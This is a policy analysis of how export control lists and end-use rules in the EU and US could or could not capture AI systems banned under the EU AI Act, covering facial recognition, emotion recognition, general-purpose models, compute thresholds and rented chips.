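Inside the EU, the Commission's position is that the ban on social scoring can apply before anyone suffers unjustified treatment, if the provider intends the system to cause it or the system is capable of causing it. During an inspection, the provider and deployer have to show what data the system uses and why the treatment is justified. An export authority could ask the seller similar questions about a foreign city, but it would be examining a customer's plans, which no list entry can describe. Social scoring therefore suits a catch-all control much better, provided the control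 names it as an end use.

### Untargeted scraping of faces

The scraping ban comes much closer to a list entry as it stands:

> Software specially designed to collect images of faces from the internet or CCTV footage, without limiting the collection to specified people, and to store them in a form that can be used to identify people in new images.

The Commission's main example is a company whose scraper searches social media for pictures containing faces and saves them with their source, location and sometimes the person's name. The software turns each face into a mathematical representation and indexes it. When a customer uploads a photograph, the system searches the index for a match. An engineer could observe each of these steps, and could test whether collection is untargeted by checking whether the software must be given a particular target before it starts. The Commission compares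 untargeted collection to a vacuum cleaner and adds that a scraper remains untargeted even if it complies with websites' requests not to be scraped.

Few lawful products would fall under this entry. It wouldn't cover software that searches for one criminal, or for the victims of traffickers who advertise on social media, because those searches are targeted. The same is true of a search engine that takes one picture and looks for matches online. The ban doesn't apply to developers who gather faces to train an image generator, because they don't store the faces to recognise anyone, and the entry wouldn't apply to them either.

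The main weakness is that a buyer can assemble the same system from parts. A general web scraper and a face-recognition package are both ordinary products, and a competent programmer can connect them. The Commission accepts the same limit for the ban, which doesn't cover every scraping tool that could help build such a database. A buyer could also collect faces one group at a time. The Commission would treat that as untargeted if the end result were the same, but an exporter classifying the software can't see the end result. The entry also wouldn't control a scraper published for everyone, because of the public domain exemption.

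The entry would not cover the finished database either. The AI Act's ban does not apply to databases that existed before February 2025 unless someone expands them by AI scraping, although EU data protection law still applies. A collection of faces may not count as an item, since it is not clearly goods, software or technology. The EU would probably have to name the databases in its controls.

### Real-time identification by police

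Police use of live facial recognition has the most measurable features of any of the bans:

> Systems and software specially designed to identify people at a distance, without their active involvement and without significant delay, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database, and able to process more than a set number of people at once.

The first boundary is between identification and verification. An identification system compares a face with many others to find out whose it is, whereas a passport gate only verifies that a traveller's face matches the photograph in the passport. The second boundary is active involvement. According to the Commission, people are actively involved only if they step consciously in front of a camera whose position encourages them to take part, so a sign announcing the cameras is not enough. The drafter could set figures for the number of faces,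 the size of the database and the delay. These systems typically observe several people at once, according to a recital of the AI Act, which supports a threshold based on the number of faces. Any such figure would become outdated as computers improved, just as the key length threshold for encryption did.

This entry would require a licence for the sale of these systems, whereas Article 5 forbids only their use by or for law enforcement. Companies may sell them to police in the EU, subject to the rules for high-risk systems. A police force may use one in real time in a public place only if national law allows it and the purpose is to search for missing people or victims of certain crimes, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or find suspects in listed serious crimes. Nobody can tell from the software whether a country has such a law or whether a force will respect it.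 Governments routinely require export licences for products that anyone may buy at home, such as machine tools and encryption.

The control list entry would also catch lawful trade, such as sales of systems that let a stadium look for people it has barred. The ban does not cover this use because the stadium is not enforcing the law. The entry would also catch sales to a police force that wants to find an abducted child and has a judge's permission. The licensing authority could approve these sales, with some delay.

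The entry would also miss harmful trade, which is a more serious problem. Police can film a demonstration, run the recording through a recognition system overnight and visit the participants the next morning. The AI Act does not ban identification after the event, though it adds safeguards for police who use it. An export entry could drop the words "without significant delay", but it would then also cover the software that detectives use to search footage of a robbery.

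### The US proposal on crowd scanning

The United States has already tried to list some of this technology. In July 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked the public for comments on new licence requirements for facial recognition software and other biometric surveillance systems. Its proposed rule, *Export Administration Regulations* (2024), would add two new unilateral controls on facial recognition. Thea Rozman Kendler, the official then in charge of export administration, said in a BIS statement that they targeted technologies "that can enable mass surveillance".

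BIS proposed to add facial recognition systems to entry 3A981, an existing crime control entry, and the software to entry 3D980. The control would have applied to systems "specially designed for mass-surveillance and crowd scanning", as the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *BIS Proposes Security Changes* reported. Exporters would have needed a licence for most countries outside NATO, with exceptions for Switzerland, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand, according to the National Law Review. Kelley Drye's *BIS Proposes New Rule on Facial Recognition Systems* (2024) described the concern that such systems could let governments monitor, track or possibly detain people unlawfully.

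The proposal relied on what a system was designed to do and on two exemptions, with no threshold for the number of faces or the size of the database. One exemption was for systems that only detect people or objects, and the other was for systems that check a person's identity to give access to a personal device or a building. Similar exemptions already applied to fingerprint equipment.

A lawyer writing in the National Law Review predicted difficult classification issues and gave airport face scans as an example. The EU's distinction between verification and identification shows why these scans are hard to classify. One boarding gate may compare a passenger with her passport photograph, while another compares her with everyone booked on the flight. The second gate identifies her from a database, but she has approached it in order to be recognised. The US exemption for access might cover both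 gates. It would be less clear how to treat the same company's cameras in the corridor behind them, which could use the same recognition engine.

BIS first asked for comments by 27 September 2024, then extended the deadline to 15 October (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). Tech Policy Press' *US Commerce Department Steps Up to Protect Human Rights* welcomed the proposal as a major advance and reported that Freedom House and several other civil society organisations backed it. The University of California's *UC Comments in Response to 2024-16498 (89 FR 60998) & 2024-22145* also supported the aim, but asked for a more specific definition of facial recognition systems that would leave out low-risk organisations and activities. Companies were mainly concerned about cost, and Gibson Dunn's *Proposed Rules Call for Significant Restrictions on Facial Recognition Technologies* (2024) warned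 that many would need stronger compliance programmes.

The university's request is hard to meet because a definition can leave out low-risk activities only if low-risk systems differ from high-risk ones. A recognition engine for a campus building may differ from one for a public square mainly in where the cameras are. BIS seems to have recognised part of the problem, because it paired the list entries with the rule on "foreign-security end users". According to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter, BIS chose end-user controls so that companies could keep selling such technology to consumers.

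The Biden administration proposed the rule less than six months before it left office, and BIS has not issued a final version under the next administration. No court or licensing officer has therefore had to decide what "crowd scanning" means.

### The other six bans

| Ban | Recognisable technical feature | Lawful uses | Measurable threshold | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Harmful manipulation | Rarely: perhaps images too brief to notice | Advertising, games, research | None for harm | Neither |
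| (b) Exploiting vulnerable people | None | Services for children, older people or people in debt | None | Neither |
| (ba) Sexual deepfakes | Realistic intimate images of identifiable people | Work with consent, virtual fitting rooms, medicine | Partly: how often a tester can produce the material | List entry for purpose-built systems |
| (bb) Child sexual abuse material | The material itself | Criminal investigations and safety testing | None needed | List entry, as a trade ban, for purpose-built systems |
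| (d) Predicting crime from profiles | A risk score for a named person | Supporting an assessment based on verifiable facts | None | Catch-all |
| (g) Sorting people by sensitive traits | Labels such as race or religion, inferred from biometric data | Balancing datasets, some police work | None needed | List entry |

The ban on manipulation is the hardest to write as a control list entry because the harm arises in the interaction between the system and its user. A chatbot that encourages a lonely customer to spend his savings may have the same code as one that keeps another customer company. Images shown too briefly to notice are an exception, since an engineer could measure how long they stay on the screen. But researchers use such images to study people's reactions, and the Commission cites that research as an example of lawful work. A catch-all control would not help much either, because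 the buyer is usually an ordinary company and the seller has no single suspicious end use to look for.

Crime prediction at least has a recognisable buyer, usually a police force. The ban applies only if the system bases its prediction solely on profiling or personality traits. The same risk score is lawful, though classed as high-risk, if it supports a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. The ban does not cover predictions about places. An entry for software that gives named people a risk score would cover tools that help courts and prison services assess reoffending, but would miss a map of "dangerous" streets that police used against the people living there. A catch-all control would let an authority ask what else the police know about a person before they act on a score.

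The ban on sorting people by sensitive traits is the best candidate for the list after face scraping, because an exporter can classify the software by its output without knowing the customer's purpose. One example is a program that takes an image of a face and returns a religion. The software doesn't have to work, since the Commission's examples of banned systems include one that "claims to be capable of deducing" a person's race from their voice.

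The entry would need an exclusion for developers who label photographs to check that a dataset represents every ethnic group fairly. The exclusion should probably be narrower than the AI Act's, which also covers police who label or filter lawfully acquired images. In the EU, courts and data protection authorities can check whether the police acquired the images lawfully. A foreign police force with no such oversight could describe almost any sorting of faces as labelling.

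A buyer could get around the entry by using software that sorts people by skin or eye colour, which the ban does not cover, and treating those categories as a substitute for race. An ordinary image classifier can also learn new categories from examples, so a ministry with enough labelled photographs could train one itself.

Of the two bans added in 2026, the one on software made to produce child sexual abuse material would be easier to write as a control list entry. Such software has almost no lawful use, so it could go straight onto a list of banned exports, as shock belts did. The entry would need a narrow exception for police investigations and for testers who check whether a system's safeguards work. Sexual deepfakes are harder to list because consent makes them lawful. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a provider whose system is meant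 for such images should include a reliable way to collect and prove the consent of the person shown. An engineer could check whether a product has this function, but not whether the consent is genuine. An examiner can also see whether the images are realistic, since the ban excludes cartoonish or physically impossible bodies.

Both bans also cover systems whose makers did not intend them for this purpose but failed to protect against it. The recitals list possible safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, training the system to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. A list entry for these systems would have to describe something missing from the product. Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce the risk, so a product could become controlled because its competitors had improved. The foreign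 buyer could also remove the safeguards after delivery.

### What is left of each ban

Some bans can be written as control list entries because the software does what the ban prohibits whenever it works as designed. An untargeted face scraper collects strangers' faces no matter who runs it, and a program that infers religion from faces sorts people by religion. The customer's identity affects only how much harm results. The same is true of software built to produce child abuse material and sexual deepfake tools with no means of obtaining consent.

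Emotion recognition, police identification and crime prediction can also go on a control list, but the list entry loses the part of each ban that separates a prohibited system from a lawful one. Removing schools and workplaces from the emotion recognition ban leaves emotion recognition in general, which the AI Act treats as high-risk and allows. Removing the public place and the police from entry (h) leaves remote biometric identification, which is also high-risk, as is crime prediction without the word "solely".

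The EU could still list the high-risk products, but it would have to argue that they are lawful in Europe because data protection authorities, courts and works councils limit what customers do with them, and that some foreign buyers face no such limits. That is a reasonable case for requiring a licence, particularly for police identification, where the buyers are few and their records are often public. It is weaker for emotion recognition, because most exports would go to shops, advertisers and call centres, and an authority would have to process all those applications to find the few that involve schools.

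The authority could reduce the burden by exempting sales to certain buyers or destinations from the licence requirement, much as the EU does for medicines that prisons could use in executions. A general authorisation might let companies sell emotion-recognition software to retailers abroad if the retailers promise not to use it on staff. But the same cameras film a retailer's customers and staff, so the authority would be relying on that promise.

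Even the stronger entries would mainly catch finished products whose makers advertise what the products do. For example, a list entry for sorting people by race would probably have covered the ethnicity recognition that two Dutch companies were selling to China's Ministry of Public Security, and the authority would not have had to show that the surveillance was covert.

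## Why a list entry cannot single out a general-purpose model

The trial entries all describe software built for a particular job. The developer of the model in case C instead trained it on a very broad collection of text and images so that it could answer questions about almost anything, and guessing a person's mood from a photograph is one of the many abilities that came with that training. To list the model for this ability, an official would have to find a feature that distinguishes it from other general-purpose models, or list them all.

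### Reading emotions without a purpose-built system

General-purpose models are already fairly good at labelling facial expressions. *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 of them on 11,072 pictures of faces, asking them to choose an emotion from a list. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, scoring 61.55%, compared with about 13% for random guessing. Most of the models recognised happiness more than 80% of the time, but hardly any recognised contempt. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored only 23.23%, largely because it answered "neutral" when a picture was blurry.

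The dedicated system in that study began as a general one. The researchers took Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open-weight model that had scored 53.78%, and fine-tuned it (trained it further for one task) on about 360,000 labelled faces. It then scored 68.84%, better than any of the general models.

Pandey, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree with the Majority*, also tested models on 11,697 video clips, each labelled by ten people who chose from seven emotions. Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer open-weight model, agreed with the majority label on 58.13% of the clips without any extra training, and on 75.40% after fine-tuning. Google's larger Gemma 4 scored 46.64%. Many of the wrong answers were defensible. On clips where the human labellers disagreed, 61.69% of Qwen3-VL-8B's errors matched a label that at least one of them had chosen, compared with about 43% expected from chance and the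 model's usual confusions between emotions.

General models do even better in a comparison with experts. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) used 2,500 computer-generated portraits that four psychology experts had rated for 40 emotions. It measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, concentrating on the five emotions the experts agreed about most. Two experts scored 0.468 against each other. Eleven open-weight general models averaged 0.553 against a single expert, and a model that other researchers had trained for exactly this task scored 0.555. But the faces were artificial, and the questioning method behind these results helped much less on real photographs.

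Models did worse in other tests. *Chehre* (2026) tested several models on 2,111 videos of facial expressions and describes their overall accuracy as low. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra scored 0.427 at picking out the dominant expression, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.435. In all of these studies the reference answers record what observers thought a face showed, so a high score doesn't mean that a model can tell what someone feels. These limits hardly matter for the ban on emotion recognition, since a weak system can still get a pupil into trouble.

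### Profiling and scoring

There is less evidence on social scoring. None of the studies here had a model run a city's scoring platform, but several tested parts of that work.

*Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) tested how well models could infer 12 personal attributes of people from the text and pictures in their social media posts. Every model beat the human participants, who averaged 36.28% correct. On occupation, Google's Gemini scored 92% and the humans 55%. *Social-HUMINT* (2026) built a language model into software that compiles profiles from people's real accounts. The software scored 97.3% on a measure that penalizes both missed facts and false ones. Its worst result, 84.1%, came from the participant with the most data online.

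The study closest to scoring itself is *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues, 2026), in which language models rated the social attractiveness of invented people from written profiles. The ratings were stable across repeated tests and put the profiles in much the same order as human ratings did, but they were harsher on the unattractive profiles and more generous to the attractive ones. A housing office that asked a model to rank applicants could get the same exaggeration.

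A general-purpose model could do the part that makes the platform in case B a scoring system, using a prompt that a clerk could write in a few minutes. The platform would still need a database and a connection to the offices that use the scores.

Developers try to prevent some of this by training language models not to infer legally protected characteristics, as Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) note in *Hidden Signals in Language*. A customer who has the weights and the ability to train the model further can undo that protection fairly easily.

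### What purpose-based wording leaves out

The trial entry for emotion recognition covered software "specially designed" to infer emotions. Under the EU's main-purpose reading, a general-purpose model is not covered, because it wasn't designed mainly to infer emotions. The first step of the American definition would catch the model, because training gave it the ability to label faces. But the second step would probably release it as software developed for general use, and its developer will have plenty of documents to prove that.

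Using the AI Act's definition in an export control list would not help, because it covers only systems "for the purpose of" reading emotions or intentions. This leaves only a small gap inside the EU, because a school that prompts a general-purpose model to read emotions from its pupils' faces is using it for that purpose, and the ban applies to the school. An export control list cannot rely on how the model is used, because the exporter has to classify the model before a school prompts it.

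Purpose-based wording does work for adapted models. It would cover Zhang and colleagues' fine-tuned model, and probably also a package in which the company in case C supplied its model with a ready-made classroom prompt and a dashboard for teachers. But the company could avoid the entry by shipping the plain model and leaving the adaptation to the customer, who could start from the code and training data that Zhang and colleagues published.

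A drafter could ignore purpose and list any software *capable of* inferring emotions from biometric data. Control lists describe some items this way, such as missiles capable of carrying a given load a given distance. For AI, this wording would cover nearly every model that accepts pictures or sound. The public domain exemption would then release most open-weight models, since anyone may download them. Sellers of closed models would need licences to export an ability that their customers could get free elsewhere.

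### ECCN 4E091: listing models by training compute

The United States made the one serious attempt to list general-purpose models, and it defined them by the amount of computation used in training rather than by purpose. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, better known for its worldwide licensing of chips, created entry 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations (single calculations, such as a multiplication). Fine-tuning counted towards the total, but collecting and preparing the data did not.

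The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains why the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controlled model weights and set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations of training compute. BIS chose weights because a model without them produces meaningless output, and because someone who holds them can more easily remove the model's safeguards. Weights are also easy to copy, so a single theft could put a model permanently out of the government's control. BIS called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance, and developers know the figure in advance because they budget compute before training. BIS saw no point in controlling models below the threshold, which were already stored all over the world and available from foreign suppliers. It expected the next generation to make it much easier to develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks.

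The licence requirement applied to every destination. BIS would presume approval for 18 allies, ten of them in the EU, and refusal for everywhere else, including the other 17 EU members. A licence exception let companies headquartered in the United States or one of those allies hold the weights in most other countries, if the storage site met strict security standards. The entry also covered foreign models trained on controlled American chips. A French company that had trained a large enough closed model on those chips would have needed a US licence to send the weights to a customer in Brazil.

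BIS left out several things:

- **Open-weight models.** BIS knew of none above the threshold, and it judged that their benefits to small companies and safety researchers outweighed the risks for the time being.
- **Further training of open-weight models**, up to 2 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the original training, whichever was higher.
- **Closed models weaker than the best open one.** Nobody would bother to steal a model when a better one was free.
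- **Remote access.** Foreign customers could go on using even the most advanced models over a network, which BIS saw as a way to spread the benefits without releasing the weights.

BIS mentioned mass surveillance among the dangers of advanced AI, but that danger did not affect what the entry covered. Although the rule listed models, it dealt with repression through a condition on use. According to AGORA's copy of the regulatory text, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, data centre operators that wanted trusted status to receive large numbers of chips had to make sure that nobody used the chips or other controlled items for censorship or "arbitrary or unlawful surveillance".

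### From non-enforcement to repeal

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule. Two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced that BIS would not enforce it. The department called the rule's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said it planned to replace them, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

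In that decision, dated 12 May 2026, GAO concluded that the announcement was a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public how it meant to use its discretion. GAO replied that a blanket instruction not to enforce a rule changes the obligations of everyone the rule covers. It also found that the Diffusion Rule, including 4E091, would remain law until Commerce formally repealed it.

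The law firm Pillsbury advised companies with large closed models to keep checking their exports against the Diffusion Rule, because the government has five years to bring a case and a later administration might take a different view. The uncertainty about future exports ended on 19 November 2026, when the formal repeal took effect. BIS said then that it had never enforced the rule, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the repeal removed 4E091.

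The repeal was a decision about industrial policy, so it is weak evidence of whether the entry would have worked. The entry was quite well designed for its purpose. A developer could calculate the number from its training records, and the exclusions removed controls that would have achieved nothing. But BIS never enforced the entry, so nobody knows how exporters would have handled the harder parts, such as working out whether their model was weaker than the best open one.

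### The threshold and the bans

Suppose the EU had copied 4E091 in order to stop exports of AI for prohibited practices. Meta's published figures show how badly the threshold would fit. The company reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight language model with 405 billion weights. That is a little over a third of the threshold. Training compute rises roughly in proportion to the number of weights and the amount of data, and Meta trained a smaller model, with 8 billion weights, on about the same amount of data. The smaller model therefore took roughly:

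3.8 × 10²⁵ × (8 ÷ 405) ≈ 7.5 × 10²³ operations

This is less than 1% of the threshold. Qwen3-VL-8B, the model that Pandey and colleagues tested on video clips, is about the same size. Its developer, Alibaba, may have used more data, but even five times as much would bring the total to only about 4% of the threshold.

Fine-tuning a model to read emotions adds almost nothing to the computation used to train it. Zhang and colleagues began their fine-tuning with 229,394 worked examples. At a generous 1,000 tokens each, that is about 230 million tokens (fragments of words or images), while Meta trained its models on about 15 trillion. Entry 4E091 allows 2 × 10²⁵ operations of further training on open models, enough to train the 8-billion-weight model from scratch more than 25 times.

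Larger models aren't reliably better at the task either. Zhang and colleagues tested versions of InternVL3, an open-weight model, with 8, 38 and 78 billion weights, which scored 60.59%, 60.77% and 57.79%. In the test by Hallmen and colleagues, a model with 1.3 billion weights did about as well as one with 14 billion. Even simple statistical classifiers, of a kind that long predates language models, can do some profiling. Agarwalla and Sayer trained such classifiers on Reddit comments converted into numbers. They could often guess a writer's gender, country of origin or personality type better than a naive guess, although the results varied with the subject of the comments.

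Compute may matter more for social scoring, because a stronger model can probably process a city's disorganised records with less help from programmers. But a city could also do the scoring with a small model by giving it one resident's file at a time.

The EU could lower the threshold, but to cover an 8-billion-weight model it would have to cut it by a factor of more than 100, to about 7 × 10²³ operations. The Commission's guidance on the AI Act uses 10²³ operations as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. A control at 7 × 10²³ would therefore cover much of the market for general-purpose models, regardless of how customers used them, and would still miss the Reddit classifiers.

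### Testing for the ability itself

One could argue that governments should test what models can do, since compute was only a stand-in for capability. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in 2025 that it would consider better measures as they became available. Entry 4E091 already contained a kind of capability test. Exporters could compare their model with the best open one on an aggregate of widely used benchmarks, either themselves or by asking BIS for a ruling. That test only released models from the control. A test that brought models under control would have to be more robust, because sellers would want their models to fail it.

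A capability test would need reference answers. Emotion recognition has them, but they are unreliable, since two experts' agreement across all 40 emotions in the portrait study was only 0.202. Social scoring has none, because there is no correct trustworthiness score for a resident. A tester could check only whether the model produces a ranking when asked, and nearly any language model will do that unless its developer has trained it to refuse.

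The test would also have to fix how the examiner questions the model, because this can decide the result. Hallmen and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored −0.001, no better than chance, when the prompt required exactly 25 emotions for every face, and 0.432 on the same pictures with a different prompt. The eleven open-weight models averaged 0.425 when they wrote out their ratings, and 0.553 when the researchers asked about one emotion at a time and used the probability that the model gave to "yes". A seller who ran the test would have an incentive to choose the method that produced the lower score. Where the export includes the weights, the examiner should also fine-tune the model, because the customer can. Fine-tuning added about 17 percentage points in the video study and 15 in the study of still pictures.

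Even a well-run test would need a cut-off, and the portrait study suggests there is no good place to put one. These are the scores on the five emotions that the experts agreed about most:

| System | Purpose-built for emotions? | Agreement with an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Hume Face, a commercial product | Yes | 0.463 |
| Weakest of the eleven general models | No | 0.513 |
| Average of the eleven general models | No | 0.553 |
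| Smaller version of the benchmark's own model | Yes | 0.555 |
| Strongest of the eleven general models | No | 0.592 |

A cut-off low enough to include the commercial product would also include all eleven general models, and excluding those models would mean excluding both purpose-built systems. Other tests might separate them better, and the fine-tuned models in the other two studies did beat the general ones. But the term "specially designed" would already cover those fine-tuned models.

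Capability tests make more sense for rare abilities. If only a few models could give a novice useful help with a chemical weapon, a test could identify them, and a licence requirement would not affect the rest of the market. Labelling faces and ranking people are common abilities, so a test for them would mostly confirm that a model is general-purpose.

The examiner could test the model's safeguards instead, as the AI Act's new bans on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material do in part. An entry might cover models that comply with requests to rate pupils' attention from a photograph. Such an entry could separate some models from others, but it would be awkward to write, because the same model may properly help a researcher study facial expressions or a person with autism read them. The entry would also do little once a customer had the weights. All eleven models in the portrait study are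 open-weight, so a school abroad could download one without buying anything from an EU company.

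## Why end-use rules lose track of a model

A control on uses works best when one exporter sends one product to a customer whose plans it can ask about. The company in case C can supply its general-purpose model as a free download, as a licensed copy or as a service on its own servers. Its choice affects whether it counts as an exporter and how much it can find out about users' plans.

| How the company supplies the model | What leaves the EU | Is the company an exporter? | What it knows about the use | What it can stop later |
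|---|---|---|---|---|
| It publishes the weights | A copy for everyone who downloads them | Yes, but an exemption usually applies | Nothing | Nothing |
| It licenses the weights to a foreign integrator | A copy for one customer | Yes | What the integrator says | Updates and support |
| It sells access over a network | The model's answers | Unsettled | Who holds the account and what they ask | The customer's access |

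### Publishing the weights

Under the EU Dual-Use Regulation, export includes making software or technology available electronically to people outside the Union, and the exporter is whoever decides to do so. A company that puts a model's weights on a public website therefore exports them to everyone outside the Union. The public domain exemption then takes them off the control list.

That exemption is a note to Annex I. The surveillance clause deals with unlisted items and contains no such exemption, so one could argue that publishing an unlisted spyware program still needs a licence. Even then, the clause depends on an intended use, and someone who publishes a model has no particular user in mind.

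US law is simpler. Most published software falls outside the Export Administration Regulations, so even the Entity List doesn't apply to it, and a listed police bureau can download an open-weight model like anyone else.

Both exemptions depend on free redistribution, so a careful developer that barred police forces from receiving its model might lose its exemption, while a developer that set no conditions would keep it.

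After publishing a model, the developer can count downloads but can't see what people do with it on their own computers. Meta attaches an acceptable use policy to its Llama models, but Alibaba released the two small Qwen models in the facial expression tests under the Apache licence, which doesn't restrict uses. Even a strict licence only gives the developer a legal claim, and the developer would have to find the user before it could bring one.

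### Licensing the weights to an integrator

Suppose the company instead licenses the weights to an integrator outside the EU, a firm that builds models into products for its own customers. The integrator truthfully says it makes customer-service software. Six months later, it fine-tunes the model to infer pupils' emotions and sells the result to schools.

The first export needs no EU licence because the model isn't on the control list, its makers didn't design it mainly for covert surveillance, and the seller knows of no weapons use. A list entry for emotion recognition could describe the classroom product, but the integrator made it abroad, and EU export controls generally don't cover what a foreign company sells in its own country.

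US rules would follow an American model further, because they also cover re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. The integrator would need a licence to install the model for a police bureau on the Entity List, but not for an ordinary school, because reading emotions is not a named end use.

The integrator may also want help adapting the model. The Dual-Use Regulation defines technical assistance broadly, to include training, advice and consulting, even by telephone or online, and exempts information in the public domain. But the EU controls on assistance, like the US limits on what Americans may do, concern weapons and military matters. An engineer could therefore spend a month teaching the integrator to make the model read emotions, and in most cases neither law would require a licence.

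The company could write its own controls into the contract, for example by banning certain uses, asking for a list of customers or reserving a right to audit. EU law requires similar controls from drug manufacturers that use the general authorisation for execution drugs, but not from model developers. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) recommends extending ownership checks to the whole chain of AI resellers and business customers. It argues that controls on named companies and countries go out of date quickly because companies can set up subsidiaries elsewhere, as the Israeli spyware maker QuaDream did to reach European buyers.

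### Access over a network

The company can also keep the weights and let customers send prompts to its servers. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its regulations. The law firm Wiley writes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS took a similar view of hosted software. A foreign customer could use a program on an American server, and this did not count as an export if she could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

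The EU position is less clear, because "making available" software in electronic form could mean letting someone use it or only letting them obtain a copy. A model's answers could also count as a technical service, and so as technical assistance, but the controls on assistance would be as narrow here as they are for the integrator.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they were. Fortune (2026) reported that this included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. The order was an "is informed" letter under Part 744, and it treated access to the two models as needing a licence.

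Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). A second letter on 26 June exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. The department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026), and Anthropic restored access the next day.

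Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order an unprecedented use of export control law because it targeted the mere use of a model instead of a transfer of technology. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when it answers a foreigner's prompt. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. The order lasted 18 days and left the legal question open.

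It did show that a government can cut off remote access overnight. But the licence requirement depended on the user's nationality, not on what the user wanted the model for. A similar order could block a particular ministry from a service, but it could not distinguish a teacher who wants help with a lesson plan from one who wants to know which pupils look bored.

### A rule for rented chips

Renting computing power raises the same problem, because chips are as general-purpose as models. Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips were legally renting them abroad. BIS responded with section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations, which took effect on 19 November 2026.

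The rule applies to the chips and does not redefine renting as an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance" to certain companies. The rule identifies these companies by the same headquarters test as the 2023 chip controls, which covers Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran. BIS reviews applications case by case.

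The rule also covers later changes of use. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia buys chips to serve local banks and then rents them to a Chinese group. According to Morrison Foerster, that change needs a licence even if the current owner had no part in the original export. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop shows its customers, because BIS considers them less of a security threat.

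The unit comes from BIS's chip rule of October 2023 and measures a chip's theoretical peak speed:

total processing performance = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × length of the numbers in bits

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is most of what a chip does when it runs a model. Including the length of the numbers lets BIS compare a chip that works quickly with short, rough numbers to one that works more slowly with long, precise ones. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, can do about 494 trillion of these operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

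2 × 494 × 16 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates 790,000,000 units with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, which also comes to 15,800 units per chip. Nvidia's newer B200 has a score of about 36,000, so around 330 of them would reach the threshold.

*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes two rentals by Chinese companies, and Asia Times describes a third by four Chinese engineers. The table lists them alongside a small model of the kind a school might use.

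| Arrangement | Chips | Approximate performance | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four engineers rent about 300 servers in Malaysia | 2,400, if each server holds eight H100s | 38 million | 3 times |
| INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, uses a data centre in Indonesia | 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell generation | 83 million | 7 times |
| Tencent rents from a Japanese provider | 15,000 B200s | 540 million | 45 times |
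| A school runs a model with 8 billion weights | 1 H100 | 15,800 | About one 760th |

The new BIS threshold is lower than it would need to be just to slow the training of the best models. Tan notes that INF Tech's 2,300 chips would be enough to fine-tune such a model but far too few to train one. In 2025, a US licence exception allowed each buyer 26,900,000 units a year, which *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75* describes as "well below" what training the most advanced models requires. The new threshold is less than half that. But BIS also wanted to stop Chinese companies from running advanced models for military and intelligence work, which takes fewer chips than training.

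The same threshold is far too high for the AI Act's bans. Running at 40% of peak speed, 760 H100s could train a model with 8 billion weights from scratch in about a month, and one chip is enough to run the finished model to infer pupils' emotions from their faces.

### Quantity, user and purpose

BIS needed three conditions to make a control on general-purpose chips workable. Without a minimum quantity, a data centre might need a licence because a student in Shanghai rented a single chip. Without a condition on the user, the rule would cover nearly every large data centre in the world. Without the exemption for recommender systems, it would also cover the everyday business of Chinese-owned shopping and video apps.

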